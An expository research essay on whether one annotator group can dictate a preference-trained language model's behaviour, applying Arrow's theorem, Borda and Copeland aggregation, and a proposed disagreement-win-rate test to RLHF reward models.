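# Testing whether one annotator group decides a trained model's behaviour

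## How annotators' choices become model behaviour, and what Arrow meant by a dictator

Preference training is the stage in building a language model at which people, called annotators, compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators often disagree, and on contested questions their disagreements follow background and culture. Because training produces a single model, it settles these disagreements, usually without anyone having chosen a rule for doing so.

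Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In this theory, a dictator is a voter whose preference always prevails. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, called on developers to use the theory when they decide whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. They warned that ad hoc methods can marginalise whole groups of the people a system affects. Testing whether one group of annotators dictates a model's behaviour requires knowing what training does with the labels and exactly what counts as a dictator.

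### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer starts from a base model, usually one that has already learned to follow instructions from written demonstrations. The model produces two or more responses to each prompt, and an annotator marks the better of two. Some developers collect more comparisons at a time. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's practice of having an annotator rank four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

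From these labels the developer trains a reward model, which gives each response y a numerical score r(y). The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. With no gap the model predicts an even split; a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices should go to the higher-scored response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting consists in finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

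L = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where the sum runs over all labels, x is the prompt, y⁺ the response that the annotator preferred, y⁻ the other one, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Each label pushes its two scores apart, and it pushes hardest where the current scores have the pair in the wrong order.

The formula treats annotators as interchangeable, assuming that each response has one underlying quality and that disagreement is noise around it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the label but isn't given to the reward model. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot for college admissions. If 80% of its users come from high-income families, most of them will prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model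 then learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it. The majority gains a little convenience while poorer students lose advice they badly need, but the training data don't reflect this difference because comparisons don't record how much the preferred answer mattered to each person.

In the last step the developer trains the policy, meaning the language model itself seen as a probability distribution over responses. The objective is

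average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how strongly the reward pulls. If the training reached its ideal optimum, the probability of each response would be proportional to its probability under the base model multiplied by exp(β r(y)). So the reward governs how the odds change, and the base model sets where they start. Take two responses to which the base model gives 10% and 90%, with the rarer one scoring higher by 1. At β = 1 its share rises to 23% and it is still the less likely answer. At β = 3 it reaches 69%. Another common method, direct preference optimisation, fits the policy to the labels without a separate reward model, but it aims at the same optimum.

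### The voting rule inside the fit

When annotators disagree, and the reward model can give every response to a prompt whatever score fits best, with unlimited labels on every pair, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. It is named after the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out this result, which has a long history in statistics and which Siththaranjan and colleagues proved for RLHF.

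The reason is short. At the best fit, no small change to any single score can lower the loss. Written out for a response y, this condition becomes an equality:

average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over rivals z of P(y preferred to z)

The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is y's actual win rate among the annotators, which is its Borda score. All the responses to a prompt are compared against the same alternatives, so a response with a higher reward always has a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher Borda score.

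Some developers collect several labels on each pair and train only on the majority label. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fitted model then ranks responses by the Copeland rule instead, meaning by how many rivals each response beats in a majority vote. This follows from the same equality, because once each share of annotators is rounded to 0 or 1, a response's average win rate depends only on how many majority votes it wins.

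For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, from best to worst. The other 40% put B first, and the table gives the result for both ways they could rank A and C.

| Ranking of the 40% | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Borda order | Copeland order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| B, A, C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | A, B, C | A, B, C |

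In the first row, most annotators rank A first, so A wins with majority labels, but the Borda order starts with B. Nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last, and Borda gives broad acceptance more weight than a narrow majority in a direct contest.

In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues built a population that agreed about most options, but half loved the rest and half were indifferent to them. The learned scores tracked the Borda score closely and departed from the average benefit to the population. However, this was a toy problem with a single dimension, whereas a real reward model is one network that scores every response to every prompt, so its scores cannot move independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem for the simplest such case, a score that is linear in fixed features of the response: in some populations, every annotator prefers one response to another, yet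 the best fit ranks the two the wrong way round, which no standard voting rule does.

Developers commonly buy only one label per pair to save money, according to Xiao and colleagues. Each pair's share is then already 0 or 1, so the Borda and Copeland orders coincide. Two groups never label the same pair in such data, so their preferences conflict only when the network generalises from one group's pairs to the other's. The two rules are best treated as idealisations of what training does to disagreement. They are useful for reasoning about it, but they can't replace examining the model.

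### Arrow's conditions and his dictator

Kenneth Arrow, an economist, published his theorem in 1951 while the modern theory of social choice was still to be built. He asked which procedures could turn individual rankings into one collective ranking, whatever the individuals happened to prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions he imposed in their now standard form. With annotator groups as the voters and responses as the options, they come to this:

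- Unrestricted domain: the procedure yields a result for every profile, that is, for every possible list of the groups' rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every group strictly prefers one response to another, the result does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): how two responses rank against each other depends only on how the groups rank those two.
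- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator.

Arrow proved that with more than two options, any procedure that meets the first four conditions has a dictator, so none meets all five.

Majority voting on each pair of responses can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This happens even though majority voting follows unanimous preferences, has no dictator, and decides each pair using only preferences about that pair. A reward model's scores are numbers, which always form a ranking, so the model must violate some other condition.

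Arrow's dictator is a voter d such that, for every pair of options x and y and every profile, if d strictly prefers x to y, then the collective ranking puts x above y. The other voters can still matter where d is indifferent. The same d must prevail in every profile, so casting the tie-breaking vote in one profile does not make a voter a dictator. For example, when three groups vote on two responses, the third decides if the first two split, and the second decides if the first and third split. Some group casts the deciding vote whenever the groups disagree, but majority voting has no dictator because no single group casts that vote in every profile.

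The phrase "every profile" matters just as much in the definition of a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the economist Aanund Hylland, who points out that with only one profile, anyone whose preferences match the result counts as a "dictator", even someone who was simply on the winning side of every issue in a perfectly democratic vote. The entry adds the case of Zelig, a committee member with no opinions of his own who copies whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three, Zelig and his neighbour always make a majority, so he meets the definition of a dictator over the profiles that can arise there, though he is a follower with no power. A set of preference labels is one profile, and often an incomplete one, so a group whose preferences match the finished model might be a dictator or might, like Zelig, have no power over the result.

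### Why the theorem does not settle the matter for trained models

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concluded that any voting rule that satisfies Pareto, transitivity and IIA must give all authority to a single annotator. Preference training doesn't satisfy IIA, so this result doesn't show that preference-trained models have dictators.

The table above shows that the Borda rule breaks IIA. In both rows, 60% prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A. The only change is that the smaller group moves C from above A to below it, yet the Borda order puts B over A in the first row and A over B in the second. IIA rules this out. The example also shows why Siththaranjan and colleagues worry about annotators who misreport their preferences. If the 40% really think C is the worst response, they can still lift B over A by claiming to prefer C to A. The Copeland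 rule also breaks IIA, though it takes three groups to show it. In the circular profile, all three responses tie. If the groups change their rankings to B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A respectively, each still ranks A and C in the same order as before, but the Copeland order now puts C above A.

In a training set, the "irrelevant" alternatives are the other responses that the developer happened to sample for the same prompt. Letting them affect how two responses compare is sometimes a defect. Halpern and colleagues report, for example, that adding near-copies of a response can shift the scores of the rest. But it is also the usual way to escape Arrow's result. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of the literature is that a rule based on rankings must weaken IIA to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Restricted reward models can override even a unanimous preference,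 so they may also fail the Pareto condition, which is another reason the theorem may not apply to them. Later work extends Arrow's result to rules that only nearly meet his conditions, but it also relies on assumptions that would need checking.

The theorem no longer forces a trained model to have a dictator, but the model may still have one, depending on the sizes of the groups and the details of the training. If the two blocs in the table are treated as two voters, majority labels make the larger bloc a dictator in Arrow's full sense, because the 60% get their whole ranking no matter what the 40% answer. Under Borda the 60% bloc isn't a dictator, as the first row shows, but a large enough bloc would be. When a bloc places x just above y, its members give x an advantage of one place. The other annotators can at most put y first and x last, which gives y an advantage of n − 1 places among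 n responses. A bloc with a share w of the annotators therefore always prevails once w > (1 − w)(n − 1), or w > (n − 1)/n. This threshold is a bare majority for two responses, two thirds for three, and eight ninths for nine. These thresholds assume idealised rules and that every annotator judges every pair, and a neural network fitted to scattered labels need not follow them.

One experiment shows how mixed the outcome can be in practice. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains about equal numbers of comparisons by helpfulness and by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both together, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%, slightly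 closer to the harmlessness model. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the three agreed with annotators 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time, so the pooled model was much closer to the helpfulness model. The halves differ in the instructions annotators followed, not in who the annotators were, but training pools labels from two groups of people in the same way. Neither half decided the pooled model's behaviour throughout, and the influence of each varied with the kind of prompt. Nobody could have predicted these numbers from Arrow's theorem or from the equal sizes of the two halves.

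Mishra points out that non-dictatorship is a weak requirement. A procedure in which two annotators share all the power satisfies it, but few people would call that procedure democratic, so finding no dictator would not show that the training procedure is democratic. Still, a dictator is the plainest case of one group deciding for all the others, and Arrow's definition is exact enough to test. The test is whether the trained model follows the preference of one annotator group, named before anyone looks at the results, whenever the groups disagree, whatever the other groups prefer.

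## Defining a dictator group for a trained model

Researchers have restated several conditions from social choice theory for preference training, but nobody appears to have published a definition of a dictator group for a trained language model. Anyone who wants to test for one has to adapt Arrow's definition of a dictator by choosing counterparts in the training process for his voters, options and collective ranking. Some of these choices affect whether a group counts as a dictator.

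### Training as a voting rule

The voters are annotator groups, and the options are responses to the same prompt. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) treats each option as a prompt together with a response, because a reward model has to score any such combination. But only comparisons within one prompt matter for a dictator. Annotators never compare responses to different prompts, and adding the same number to all the scores for a prompt leaves the training loss unchanged, so the labels don't determine how responses to different prompts compare.

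Take a comparison c between responses y and y′ to a prompt x. Write s_g(c) = +1 if most members of group g prefer y, −1 if most prefer y′, and 0 if the group splits evenly. A profile s lists these values for every group and every comparison. The base model, the loss and the optimiser stay fixed, so training turns each profile into a reward model, and the reward model gives a verdict on c:

F_c(s) = sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

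Two training runs on the same labels can give different results because training goes through the data in random order. Fixing the random seed, or taking the majority result across runs, ensures that F_c has one output for each set of labels.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cautions that Arrow's conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, because Arrow dealt with rankings of discrete options and RLHF optimises continuous rewards. Taking the sign of the gap between two scores turns them back into a ranking, which is all the definition of a dictator needs. However, a tiny gap then counts as much as a huge one.

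The verdict could also be defined as the response that the policy gives more often. The two versions need separate definitions because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them. The policy starts from the base model's odds, so a response that begins at 10% against 90% needs a reward advantage of more than 2.2/β before the policy gives it more often. The reward model could therefore score a group's preferred response higher in every comparison while the policy still gives the other response most of the time. A claim that a group is a dictator must specify whether it is about the reward model's verdicts or the policy's.

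### The exact definition

A group d is a dictator group if F_c(s) = s_d(c) for every comparison c and every profile s in which s_d(c) is not 0.

"Every profile" includes preferences about comparisons other than c. Under IIA, a separate function for each pair of responses would map the groups' preferences about that pair to a verdict, which is how Mossel (2009) writes voting rules in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*. Preference training breaks IIA, so the labels on other comparisons are also inputs to the verdict on c. A group might get its preferred verdict on c whatever the others prefer about c, but lose it when they change their preferences about a third response.

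A tester can still hold all the other labels at their recorded values and vary only the preferences about c. This gives a function f_c(s_1(c), …, s_n(c)). If no group splits evenly, f_c has four possible inputs for two groups and eight for three. It is much easier to tabulate than F_c, but a group that decides f_c is decisive only when the other labels have those recorded values.

Arrow's dictator decides the outcome only when she strictly prefers one option to another. Mossel and Tamuz (2009), in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem*, give the example of a company whose chief executive has the first say on every ranking. When she is indifferent between two options, a majority vote of the employees can decide, and she is still a dictator. Likewise, when a dictator group splits evenly on a comparison, other annotators can decide the outcome,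 so such comparisons are not evidence for or against the group being a dictator.

Uneven splits within a group cause more trouble, because training uses individual labels rather than each group's majority preference. Suppose that group A has 60% of the annotators and group B has 40%, that B prefers y′ by 95 to 5, and that a prompt has only these two responses. If A prefers y by 95 to 5, y gets 59% of the labels and wins. If A prefers y by 51 to 49, y gets only 33% and loses. Each group's majority preference is the same in both cases, so those preferences alone don't determine which response wins. The simplest repair is to consider only profiles in which all members of a group give the same answer. The definition then describes what a group could decide if its members agreed, and a group whose members disagree may decide less.

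### Sparse labels, unseen responses and assignment

Social choice theory usually studies elections in which a fixed set of voters ranks a fixed list of candidates. Dai and Fleisig describe how much preference training differs from this. The possible prompts and responses are infinite, and developers often pick the prompts by hand. Each annotator judges a few responses, and each response is judged by a few annotators, who may not resemble the rest. The goal also differs, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig distinguish combining people's preferences from generalising them to new responses, and observe that research on RLHF has dealt almost exclusively with generalising.

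Most of a profile in Arrow's sense is therefore missing from the training data. A group has a preference about a response it never saw, in that most members would choose one way if asked, but the training data doesn't record it. Dai and Fleisig deal with this by defining unanimity over all options, seen or unseen. They call a preference model unanimous if, whenever everyone in the population prefers one option to another by more than a margin ε, the model scores it higher by more than ε. They define two further conditions in the same form, and note that the three differ mainly in which voters have to agree. They don't define a dictator, but the same form gives a definition if only one group has to agree. Group d is a dictator if, whenever it prefers one response to another by more than the margin, the model scores that response higher by more than the margin, whatever everyone else prefers.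 Testing this means asking the group's members about new responses, because agreement on the training comparisons might only show that the network memorised them.

Sparse labels also allow a kind of control that ordinary elections lack. If a developer sends all medical prompts to doctors, nobody else's opinion about medical answers enters training. If training can also change the scores for those prompts independently of the rest, the doctors' preference decides the result there whatever other groups think, even if doctors supply only 2% of all the labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a separate weight on each query, equal to the share of that query's labels that the annotator supplies. The doctors' weights add up to 1 on medical prompts, which can't be seen from their share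 of the whole dataset.

This can be called decisiveness by assignment, because it comes from how the developer divides the labelling between groups. It would disappear if the developer sent the same prompts to everyone. A developer could detect it by collecting labels from other groups on some of the medical prompts, retraining the model, and checking whether its verdicts change. In a real network, the doctors' control is likely to be incomplete already, because labels on related prompts, such as those about diet or exercise, also shift the scores of medical answers.

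### Near-dictators and dictators over a topic

A single contrary verdict in a single profile is enough to disprove an exact dictatorship, so a useful definition needs some tolerance. Mossel measures the distance between two voting rules F and G as the probability that they give different results,

D(F, G) = P[F(s) ≠ G(s)],

where each voter independently picks a ranking at random. A near-dictator is then a group whose own preference is a rule at a small distance from the actual one.

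For a trained model, it makes sense to compute this distance for each comparison and then average the results. Mossel's version compares whole rankings, which is too strict when there are many comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, a group that had only a 0.1% chance of losing each verdict, independently of the others, would lose at least one in 63% of profiles.

The tolerance has to be small because a group can match most verdicts without being a dictator. Under majority voting among three equal groups, each group matches the verdict in 6 of the 8 possible profiles, or 75%, and with five groups the figure is 69%. Real groups also agree much more often than random ones. If two groups agree on 90% of comparisons and the model's verdict matches theirs whenever they agree, a group that loses every dispute still matches 90% of the verdicts. So the tolerance should apply to the profiles on which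 the groups disagree.

A tester could in principle skip the counting and infer a near-dictator from a version of Arrow's theorem, but the conditions are too strict to use in practice. Mossel proves that a rule which satisfies IIA and rarely produces cycles must be close to a dictatorship, unless some outcomes are almost fixed in advance. Mossel and Tamuz report a counterpart for rules which always produce a ranking, as reward models do, and which satisfy IIA in most profiles. To guarantee a distance proportional to ε, Mossel's theorem requires the probability of a cycle to be below exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C, which is exp(−C × 10²¹) at ε = 0.1. Mossel expects that much better bounds are possible.

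A topic-limited dictator is a group that is decisive over every comparison within a stated topic. Arrow's theory allows for such dictators if one drops the Pareto condition but keeps IIA and the requirement of a ranking. Mossel shows that the options then fall into blocks, with a fixed order between the blocks and a separate dictator inside each block of three or more. In preference training, no comparison crosses from one prompt to another, so doctors might well dictate the medical answers and programmers the answers about code. The tester has to fix the topic in advance, because otherwise any group that wins a few comparisons counts as a dictator over the "topic" made up of those comparisons.

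### Other forms of control, and one profile's worth of evidence

Several other arrangements can resemble a dictatorship in the data:

- A vetoer can keep a response from winning but cannot make it win. For example, an answer that gives a drug dose might outscore a refusal only if pharmacists and patients both prefer it, so the pharmacists can keep the refusal on top by themselves but can't put the dose there.
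- An oligarchy is a set of groups that prevails whenever its members agree, and in which each member can block the others. For example, the model might follow teachers and parents against everyone else when they agree, and score the two answers within the margin ε of each other when they don't.
- An inverse dictator always gets the opposite of what it prefers. For example, a conversion script might swap the "preferred" and "rejected" columns for the vendor that supplies most of the labels, and the model would then give its highest scores to what those annotators liked least.
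- An imposed outcome stays the same whatever any group prefers. For example, a model might decline to endorse a political candidate even after every group has switched to preferring an endorsement, perhaps because of its base model or its instructions.

Mossel counts an inverse dictator, a group whose preferences the outcome always reverses, as a dictator. The difference between the two matters a great deal to a developer, and a test that only checks whether a group's labels change the outcome would miss it. Imposed outcomes can also mislead a test, because a group that always wanted the model to stay neutral matches an imposed neutrality perfectly but has no influence on it.

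The table gives the verdict under each arrangement for two groups, A and B, in all four profiles.

| Rule | Both prefer y | A prefers y, B prefers y′ | A prefers y′, B prefers y | Both prefer y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is a dictator | y | y | y′ | y′ |
| A is an inverse dictator | y′ | y′ | y | y |
| A and B form an oligarchy | y | tie | tie | y′ |
| Either group can veto y′ | y | y | y | y′ |
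| y is imposed | y | y | y | y |

For each comparison, a dataset contains only one combination of group preferences. Suppose that A prefers y, B prefers y′, and the trained model scores y higher. This result fits a dictatorship by A, but it also fits a rule that always favours y and a rule that favours y′ only if both groups prefer it. Two groups without ties have four possible combinations of preferences, which allows 16 rules for each comparison, and observing the model's verdict for one combination rules out only eight of them.

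Inferring that a group is a dictator because it wins on hundreds of pooled comparisons requires neutrality, the assumption that if the voters line up the same way on two different comparisons, the verdicts also go the same way. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Feldman and Serrano (2008) study what follows from a single fixed profile. IIA has no content in that setting because there is no second profile to compare with, and neutrality is its natural replacement. Given neutrality and a version of the Pareto condition, they prove that with two voters a single contested win makes the winner a dictator.

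Trained models don't satisfy neutrality. Siththaranjan and colleagues' pooled reward model leaned towards the harmlessness data on jailbreaks and towards the helpfulness data on ordinary requests, so its rankings depended on the responses' content as well as on who preferred them. A group may therefore win every recorded dispute because of the kinds of comparison the developer collected.

The definition of a dictator group should cover all possible profiles, not just the actual one the model learned from. Nguyen (2019) grants that there is only one actual profile whenever people need an aggregation rule, but notes that Arrow had reasons for requiring a rule to cover all of them. A rule has to be in place before anyone knows what people will prefer. Developers are in this position too, since they reuse one training procedure on new labels. A group that dictates through the procedure will do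 so again when opinions have changed.

Success on familiar profiles is poor evidence of success on unfamiliar ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes experiments by Hornischer and Terzopoulou in which neural networks learned to imitate known voting rules. The networks predicted the winners accurately but often violated the conditions that define those rules. An and Du think this is partly because such conditions concern profiles that never occurred, while training fits one example at a time. They list as an open problem how to certify learned voting rules beyond testing them on a finite sample. Testing every profile is infeasible, since two groups and 100 comparisons on separate prompts already allow 2²⁰⁰ profiles, or about 10⁶⁰. A tester can retrain the model on only a few of these, so the results can disprove an exact dictatorship or make one likely,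 but cannot prove it.

### When the output is random

A policy samples its answers, so recording only which of two responses it gives more often discards how often it gives each one. Social choice theory describes random outcomes like these with the random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed weight λ, the weights add up to 1, and a lottery with those probabilities picks the voter whose preference becomes the outcome. If group A has weight 0.6 and everyone else opposes it, A's answer appears 60% of the time.

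A group is a dictator in Arrow's sense only if its weight equals 1. A group with a weight of 0.95 is a near-dictator, because when all the other groups unite against it, the model gives their answer only 5% of the time. Recording only the more frequent answer would hide this difference, because any group with a weight above one half would look like a complete dictator. If a developer sets the model to always give its likelier answer, such a group does become a complete dictator.

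Buying one label per comparison from a randomly chosen annotator is itself a random dictatorship over the training comparisons, because whoever gets the comparison decides its label. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that something similar holds for the trained model. They study RLHF that pools labels without regard to who gave them, and they assume that each person's utility, like the model's score, is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. For a query z, let α_z be the difference between the two responses' features, μ_z the share of labels that favour the first response, and θ the fitted feature weights. The loss is lowest when

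average over z of α_z × (σ(α_z · θ) − μ_z) = 0.

This means the model's choice probabilities match the label shares on average, with each query weighted by its features. Under the assumption about utilities, a person's expected benefit from the model depends only on this average. Each person's expected benefit is therefore the same under the trained model as under a procedure that answers each query by picking one of its labellers at random and copying that labeller's choice.

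This is a random dictatorship with fixed weights only if three further conditions hold. The mix of queries must be the same in training and in use, annotators must always choose the response they prefer, and each annotator's share of the labels must be the same on every query. These shares are the weights λ. If the shares differ between queries, the weights do too, with decisiveness by assignment as the extreme case. If annotators choose inconsistently, the equivalence is only approximate, but the error shrinks exponentially as their choices become more consistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues remark that developers already set the weights implicitly when they decide who joins the labelling pool.

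The equivalence concerns expected benefit, and single comparisons can turn out very differently. Suppose that 60% of annotators like detail more than they dislike jargon, while the other 40% dislike both. Two kinds of query are common: a detailed answer against a plain one, and an answer with jargon against one without. A third kind, one tenth as frequent as each of these, sets an answer with both detail and jargon against an answer with neither. The majority prefers the answer with both. Solving the equation above gives these results:

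| First response in the query | Random dictatorship | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 60% | 65% |
| With jargon | 0% | 5% |
| Detailed, with jargon | 60% | 9% |

All the conditions of the theorem hold, yet a majority with a weight of 0.6 gets its preferred answer on the rare queries only 9% of the time. In the labels, everyone dislikes jargon but opinions on detail are divided, so the model learns a large penalty for jargon and a small bonus for detail. The majority's labels on the rare queries show which of the two it cares about more, but there are too few of these queries to correct this. Even with a weight of 0.95, the majority would get its preferred answer on them only 63% of the time.

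Another limit in applying the theorem to language models is that it is exact only if training adjusts the weights on fixed features, as when a developer trains a final layer on top of a frozen network. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are only approximate if training also changes the network's internal representation, and they leave measuring the error to future work. A group's share of the labels is a sensible first guess at its weight, but the example shows how far off that guess can be for a particular kind of comparison.

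## Measuring who wins when groups disagree

The simplest test for a dictator group needs only a trained model and a set of comparisons with a record of who gave each label. The tester counts how often the model's choice matches each group's on the comparisons where the groups disagree. It would match a dictator group's choice every time. It can also match another group's choice almost every time, for instance because that group is usually in the majority, so the test is better at ruling out dictators than at confirming one.

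Researchers have often compared models with the opinions of different groups, and a few have looked separately at the items annotators disagree on. Nobody appears to have published the whole procedure for a language model and the groups whose labels trained it.

### The procedure

The tester needs comparisons that the model did not see in training, and several members of every group have to judge each one. There are then five steps:

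1. For each comparison c between responses y and y′, find each group's preference s_g(c) from its members' labels.
2. Discard the comparisons on which no two groups have opposite preferences.
3. Sort the rest, the contested comparisons, by which groups are on each side.
4. Record the verdict F_c of the reward model or the policy on each.
5. Count how often the verdict matches each group's preference, within each pattern of disagreement and then overall.

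The overall figure is the disagreement win rate. If C is the set of contested comparisons on which group g has a preference, and n is their number, then

W_g = (1/n) × Σ 1[F_c = s_g(c)],

where the sum runs over C and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. With two groups, one group's win is the other's loss, so the two rates add up to 1. With three or more, several groups can win the same comparison.

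If a policy samples its answers, the tester can replace the 1 or 0 with the probability that the policy gives g's preferred response rather than the other one. Under a random dictatorship with two groups and fixed weights, these probabilities average to g's weight.

### What known rules would produce

A win rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose three groups of equal size each prefer y or y′ independently and with equal probability. Of the eight possible profiles, two are unanimous and six are contested. Each of the first three rows in the table covers two of the contested profiles.

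| Who opposes whom | Majority rule | A is a dictator | Verdict unrelated to any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B and C | B and C win | A wins | Each side wins half the time |
| B against A and C | A and C win | A and C win | Each side wins half the time |
| C against A and B | A and B win | A and B win | Each side wins half the time |
| Win rate of A | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Win rate of B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
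| Win rate of C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Under majority rule, a group loses only when both other groups disagree with it, so it wins four of the six contested profiles, while a dictator wins all six.

A group with no influence wins half the contested profiles only if the verdict is unrelated to every group's preference. If A is a dictator among three groups, B has no influence but still wins a third of the contested profiles, those in which it agrees with A against C. A powerless group beside a dictator wins none when there are only two groups, and 47% when there are five independent groups. A rate near one half therefore doesn't identify a group that the model ignores.

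Majority rule and a dictatorship by A produce different verdicts only in the table's top row, where A stands alone. A group's win rate when it stands alone is therefore the most informative number, and the tester should report it separately from the overall win rate, which also depends on how often each pattern of disagreement occurs. Suppose C is the lone dissenter in 80% of contested comparisons, and A and B in 10% each. Under majority rule, A and B each win 90% of these comparisons and C wins 20%, though all three have the same power.

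The number of patterns grows quickly, from three with three groups to 15 with five. Some will contain very few comparisons, so with many groups it may be practical to report only the patterns in which one group opposes all the rest.

### How many contested comparisons are enough

For rates that aren't close to 0 or 1, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

W ± 1.96 × √(W(1 − W)/n).

At a win rate of one half, 100 contested comparisons give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, 385 give 5 points, and 1,068 give 3. These figures assume the comparisons are independent. If the dataset has several comparisons for each prompt, the tester should resample whole prompts to estimate the interval.

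The formula breaks down for a group that never loses, because the interval then has no width. The tester can instead find the highest loss rate that would still make an unbroken run of wins plausible. A group that loses 5% of the time has just under a 5% chance of winning 59 comparisons in a row, so 59 wins without a loss are evidence, at 95% confidence, that the true loss rate is below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 straight wins. These should be comparisons on which no other group agrees with the group being tested. In the table's example, they make up only a third of the contested comparisons, so the tester would need about 180 contested comparisons for the 5% limit or 900 for the 1% limit.

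Contested comparisons can be scarce, and their number depends heavily on how the tester treats ties. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. The two experts disagreed half the time. When a split within either group counted as a tie, the crowdworkers and experts picked opposite winners on only 2.5% of comparisons, or about 260. Breaking ties by a fixed order of labels raised this to 29.8%, or about 3,100, but many of these disagreements came from the tie-breaking rule. The smaller count is therefore safer to use, and its margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

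Jha also restricted the analysis to the 2,885 comparisons on which both pools were internally unanimous. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. The restriction avoids ties, but it leaves out comparisons on which annotators within a pool disagreed, where the model might treat the two groups differently.

### What researchers have measured

One of the closest existing measurements concerns individual annotators. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 online posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and tested them on 1,892 posts. The annotators had disagreed on 950 of them.

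A classifier trained on majority labels matched the majority label about 80% of the time when the annotators agreed. Muhumuza and colleagues write that on disputed posts, roughly 70% of predictions matched the majority label and 30% matched a dissenting annotator, but their detailed results give 58% and 29%. The remaining 13% presumably went to a label that none of the three annotators had chosen. Excluding these, 67% of predictions on disputed posts matched the majority.

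Each disputed post had two annotators on one side and one on the other, so the average annotator won about 48% of disputes. If the classifier had always followed the majority, the average would have been 67%. Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, but averaged these outputs to get its final prediction. This classifier matched the dissenter only slightly more often, 31% of the time.

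These numbers describe annotators rather than groups, because HateXplain has no demographic data. The annotators in the majority also change from post to post, so the majority isn't one fixed voter who could be a dictator.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports similar figures for Arabic comments that annotators labelled as sexist or not sexist. When annotators disagreed on a comment, the models' predictions differed from the majority label 30–45% of the time. Because there were only two labels, each of those predictions matched the lone dissenter's label, though a standard accuracy score counts it as an error.

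Jha comes closer to testing groups, because the crowd and the experts are fixed pools. Three open-weight language models judged a sample of MultiPref comparisons. Where the pools' majority labels differed, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the crowd 46.3% of the time, the experts 34.0%, and neither 19.7%, which was possible because the judges could also call a tie. Among the verdicts that matched either pool, the crowd's share was more than half but well short of all with every model: 57.6% with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 55.4% and 54.3% with the other two.

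These rates measure resemblance rather than influence, since Jha had no record of whose preferences had trained the three models. The models' verdicts were also unstable. When Jha swapped the order of the two responses, the models reversed their preference on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of comparisons. When only the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict just 47.2% of the time. A standard reward model is easier to test than a language model acting as a judge, because it scores each response separately and so order can't affect its verdict.

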